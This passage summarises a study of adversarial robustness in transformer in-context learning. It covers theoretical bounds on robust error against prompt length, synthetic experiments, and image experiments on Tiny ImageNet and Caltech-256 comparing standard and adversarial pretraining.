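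The average of $y_ix_i$ over $N$ examples is $U\mu$ plus noise of length about $\sqrt{d/N}$, so its angle to $U\mu$ is about $1/\sqrt N$. Using this average as the weight vector reduces the margin by about $\sqrt d/(2N)$ on average. Without an attack, the margin is of order $\sqrt d$, so the reduction hardly matters. An attack leaves only a constant margin, so $N$ must be at least of order $\sqrt d$ to keep the reduction smaller than the remaining margin.

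When $d=10{,}000$, $\Sigma=I$, $\|\mu\|_2=100$ and $b=99$, the lowest possible robust error is 15.9%. With one example in the prompt, the standard error is almost zero but the robust error is almost 100%. The robust error falls to 31% with 100 examples and 17% with 1,000. The lower bound holds at every depth because a deeper model still has to find the orientation from the prompt.

### Experiments on synthetic tasks and images

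Kumano tested the theory with $d=100$, ten relevant features with different variances ($r=10$), and an attack of length 0.8, about 40% of the length of $\mu$. With 40,000 pretraining tasks and prompts of 100,000 examples, the robust error of the adversarially pretrained model fell as layers were added. It was already close to the robust Bayes error with two layers and essentially reached it with ten. The robust error of the ten-layer model from standard pretraining stayed far above this minimum. Each layer had only four trainable numbers, in a parameterisation that makes the model treat all orientations alike. This makes training much easier than with full matrices.

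Another test used ten layers, 1,000 pretraining tasks and shorter prompts.

| Examples in the prompt | Standard: clean accuracy | Standard: robust accuracy | Adversarial: clean accuracy | Adversarial: robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84.6% | 63.5% | 84.8% | 67.8% |
| 100 | 98.0% | 45.1% | 93.6% | 76.6% |
| 1,000 | 98.4% | 45.1% | 94.0% | 77.6% |

The highest possible robust accuracy for this problem is about 77.8%, which the adversarially pretrained model almost reaches with 1,000 examples. The standard model becomes more accurate but less robust as the prompt grows from 10 to 100 examples. At 1,000 examples, its robust accuracy has a standard deviation of 13 points between runs. Weights exactly proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$ would be about 5% accurate under attack, so standard training had not fully converged to its theoretical solution.

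The image experiments used six-layer transformers with ordinary softmax attention, which the theorems do not cover. Each prompt contained 50 examples from each of two classes, and the test classes did not appear in pretraining. Kumano first used principal component analysis to reduce each image to a few hundred numbers, and the adversary perturbed the query image's numbers.

| Dataset | Standard: clean accuracy | Standard: robust accuracy | Adversarial: clean accuracy | Adversarial: robust accuracy |
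|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | 77.4% | 27.6% | 67.0% | 52.8% |
| Caltech-256 | 78.0% | 23.8% | 74.6% | 62.4% |

Adversarial pretraining roughly doubled robust accuracy on Tiny ImageNet and more than doubled it on Caltech-256, but reduced clean accuracy by 10.4 and 3.4 points respectively. The two classes were equally common in the tests, so always giving the same answer would be 50% accurate under any attack. The adversarially pretrained model's robust accuracy was less than 3 points above that baseline on Tiny ImageNet and more than 12 points above it on Caltech-256, so the Caltech-256 result is much stronger evidence that robustness can carry over to new classes. The attack was fairly strong. On Caltech-256 it could change each colour value by about 0.02 on average, on a 0-to-1 scale, which is more than twice what the usual $\ell_2$ radius for CIFAR-10 allows.
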